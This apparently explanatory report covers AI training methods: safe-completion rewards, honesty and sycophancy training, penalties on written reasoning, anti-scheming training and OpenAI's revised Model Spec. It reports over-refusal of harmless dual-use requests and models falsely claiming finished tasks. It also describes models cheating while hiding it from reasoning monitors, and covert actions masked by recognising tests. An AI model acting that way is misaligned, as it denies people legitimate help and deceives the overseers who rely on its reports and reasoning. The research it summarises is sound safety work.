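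Whether the model refuses depends mostly on what a request suggests about the user's intentions. Yuan and colleagues give the example of two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the one that asks outright how to light the material. A user who was refused could have gotten the information by rephrasing the question.

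Refusal training also causes refusals of harmless requests. Many questions in biology and computer security are dual-use, meaning that a student and an attacker might ask them in the same words. If the model can only comply or refuse, the people who write the policy have to choose between refusing a whole subject, such as virology, and allowing dangerous details. The model then tends to refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Bakman and colleagues found a similar effect with demonstrations, where what the model learned about one kind of question carried over to others that it represented similarly.

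### Rewarding answers that are both safe and useful

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI switched to a method it calls safe completions. The demonstrations now show three kinds of reply. The model answers harmless requests in full, gives general guidance without operational detail when a subject is restricted, and otherwise declines with a short reason and some alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one score rates how safe the answer is and another how helpful it is, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

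$$r = h \cdot s$$

A serious violation of the policy gets a safety score $s$ of zero, and a minor one gets an intermediate score. An answer can get a high helpfulness score $h$ by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative.

The table applies this formula to four possible replies to a dual-use question, using invented scores. The last column shows each reward minus the average, as in GRPO, so training makes replies with negative values less probable.

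| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| General guidance | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.4 |

The method still penalizes dangerous answers, so it isn't purely additive. But it also penalizes bare refusals, which refusal training would have rewarded, and it makes replies that the developer has described more likely.

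### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusals and one with safe completions. Both versions received the same amount of safety training and were otherwise identical. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, though these two models differ in many other ways.

Outside reviewers read the models' answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behavior and compared them without knowing which model wrote which. They used their own judgment and never saw OpenAI's policy. The helpfulness percentages don't add up to 100 because reviewers could declare a tie.

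| | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

A language model also graded answers to about 9,000 prompts on a wider range of subjects. In the controlled pair, safe completions made answers to dual-use requests safer. Safety stayed about the same on harmless and malicious requests, though it fell slightly on malicious requests for illicit help. GPT-5 Thinking's safety score was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

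The grader scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, for safe answers only. In the controlled pair, helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with some safety advice 2, so a model could gain a full point just by adding advice to its refusals. The reviewers' preference is better evidence that the answers became more useful.

Helpfulness rose only a little on harmless requests. If refusal training had made the model refuse many of them, the gain should have been large, since each of those refusals would have scored 1 out of 4. So unnecessary refusals may have been fairly rare in the controlled model. However, the grader tended to classify ambiguous requests as malicious, so some of the improvement on reasonable requests may have been counted in the malicious group.

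The unsafe answers also became less dangerous. The reviewers rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe in the controlled pair, and half as many for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's. One would expect this if the new model had learned to leave out details, whereas a model trained only to comply or refuse gives a complete answer when it mistakes a harmful request for a safe one.

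The controlled comparison supports giving a model a better alternative than a bare refusal, but it doesn't test whether developers can do without penalties. OpenAI also made two changes at once, judging the answer instead of the request and rewarding useful alternatives, so either could explain the result. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a steering method closer to the second change alone. The method keeps the model's existing refusal boundary and steers the replies toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

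OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an exercise in which 25 outside testers with backgrounds in defense, intelligence and law enforcement tried to get help planning violent attacks. In blind comparisons with o3, they judged GPT-5 Thinking safer 65 percent of the time. OpenAI attributes this to both the safe-completions training and differences in how much detail the answers gave. A Microsoft team also found GPT-5 Thinking at least as safe as o3 in most of the critical categories it tested.

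The faster version of GPT-5, which answers without long reasoning, did significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on requests for illicit help but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and on sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the sexual content by hand and judged the violations to be of low severity.

### Rewarding honesty and penalizing flattery

OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to change two other behaviors in GPT-5. The first method added a desired behavior. Earlier reasoning models, including o3, sometimes claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't done. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, for example because a tool was broken or an image was missing, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The table shows how often each model gave a deceptive answer.

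| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model can't overcome | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

All three tests closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, a public collection of questions that have no proper answer, the share that the model correctly declined to answer rose only from 44 to 53 percent. This suggests that the training generalized, but much less than the table implies.

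In the second method, which was closer to a penalty, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The average sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the faster version of GPT-5. In early tests, sycophantic answers became 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

Both faults became much rarer, one after training that rewarded a specific good behavior and the other after training that penalized a specific bad one. It is unclear from these figures which approach works better, because the faults differ and neither result has a control. The second result shows that a penalty can substantially reduce bad behavior in a full-sized model, at least when the developer can score that behavior directly in the answer.

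OpenAI also checked for deception in real conversations. An automated monitor read the models' written reasoning and flagged about 4.8 percent of o3's responses and 2.1 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's as deceptive. On a labeled test set, 81 percent of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84 percent of the deceptive responses. But a monitor like this works only if models keep writing down what they are doing.

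### Penalties on written reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this text often mentions a plan to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model during training when such plans appeared in its reasoning. The model still cheated often but learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning.

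This can happen because of how the reward is calculated. Suppose that a cheat always passes the tests and earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, and mentioning a cheat in the reasoning loses 0.5. Cheating openly then earns 0.5 and cheating silently earns 1. Raising the penalty to 0.8 makes open cheating worth less than honest work, but silent cheating still earns the most, and no penalty on the reasoning alone can change that.

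Google came across the same problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26 percent more frequent. The share of cheats that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A LessWrong post, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), quotes the passage with these measurements.

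These figures measure different things. If the number of cheats rose by the same 26 percent as the telltale features, there would have been 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent cheats would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, even though the model used far fewer words about cheating. A monitor that read the reasoning could still have caught most of the cheats, but it would have missed more than a third of them, up from about a ninth.

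Google also had a comparison run in which the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning. In that run, the amount of language about cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The cause of the increase in cheating is less clear, because reinforcement learning can encourage cheating even without a penalty on the reasoning.

Both results fit the idea that a penalty can hide a mechanism without removing it. But both concern a penalty on what the model writes about its conduct, so they don't show that penalizing the conduct itself would fail. If a developer can detect cheating in the solution, penalizing it there lowers the reward for cheating whether or not the model writes about it.

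Google now cites its accidental run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI has committed to keeping its models' reasoning as easy to monitor as possible, and in April 2026 it added tests of this to the GPT-5 system card. On average, a monitor could learn more about a model's conduct from GPT-5 Thinking's reasoning than from o3's. Both models were also poor at changing how they reason when a user asks them to, which may make it harder for them to hide a plan. According to Vincent Cheng, Gemini models generally have more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's do.

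### Anti-scheming training and models that recognize tests

A model is scheming if it pursues its own aims in secret while appearing to cooperate. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, tried to train scheming out of two of OpenAI's reasoning models. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues describe the work in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The training used the method OpenAI had used to teach o3 its safety policies, but with a short set of principles about honesty. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and tell the model to instead share its reasoning with people and report conflicts between its instructions.

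With help from an outside organization, the researchers measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information, in many situations unlike those in training. The rate for o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 percent, a large effect on a full-sized model.

However, the trained models also recognized more often, in their written reasoning, that they were being tested. When the researchers altered this reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if it treated the situation as a test and more if it didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests, and the rate in real use could be higher than 0.4 percent. The result shouldn't be dismissed entirely, because wanting to be honest can also lower the rate, but the study doesn't show exactly how much each contributed.

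The same doubt applies to many results in developers' reports, because a test is easier for a model to recognize the more it differs from ordinary use. Measurements from real conversations are less vulnerable, so OpenAI's figures for sycophancy toward real users are more convincing than its scores on fixed prompts. Harmful conduct by AI agents, however, is probably too rare in ordinary conversations to measure this way.

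In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a method for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Apollo developed the method with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and the paper considers anti-scheming training as one application. Such measurements could help establish whether a training run rewarded honesty itself or the ability to recognize a test.

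### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

Developers' published rules show which behaviors they are trying to add or suppress. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its rules, called the Model Spec, around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models now taking more consequential actions and needing good judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover.

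Kutasov and colleagues had a similar reason for training on explanations of Claude's values. But the new Spec keeps its firm safety boundaries and drops some of the traits that earlier versions described, so it isn't a simple move from prohibitions to desired traits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that OpenAI removed sections, previously classed as style guidance, where it had told the model to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz finds the new version similar in substance to the old one and thinks it still consists of rules for action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasizes character.

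The revision is evidence of what OpenAI considers good practice, but not of whether training on values works better than training on rules. OpenAI tests how well its models follow the Spec, but the results so far predate the revision. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six models on 596 prompts covering every section of the earlier Spec. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, o3 80 percent and GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 percent, so the improvement appears to have leveled off after GPT-5.

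These scores can't isolate the effect of any training method either. The Spec changed after OpenAI trained the older models, which puts them at a disadvantage. The prompts are mostly simple everyday requests that don't try to trick the model. GPT-5 Thinking, which got the highest score, graded all the answers. Guo and Wolfe had people check the prompts and the grading instructions, but a grader may still favor answers like its own.

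Training on the revised Model Spec has only begun. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods to build the principles into their behavior.
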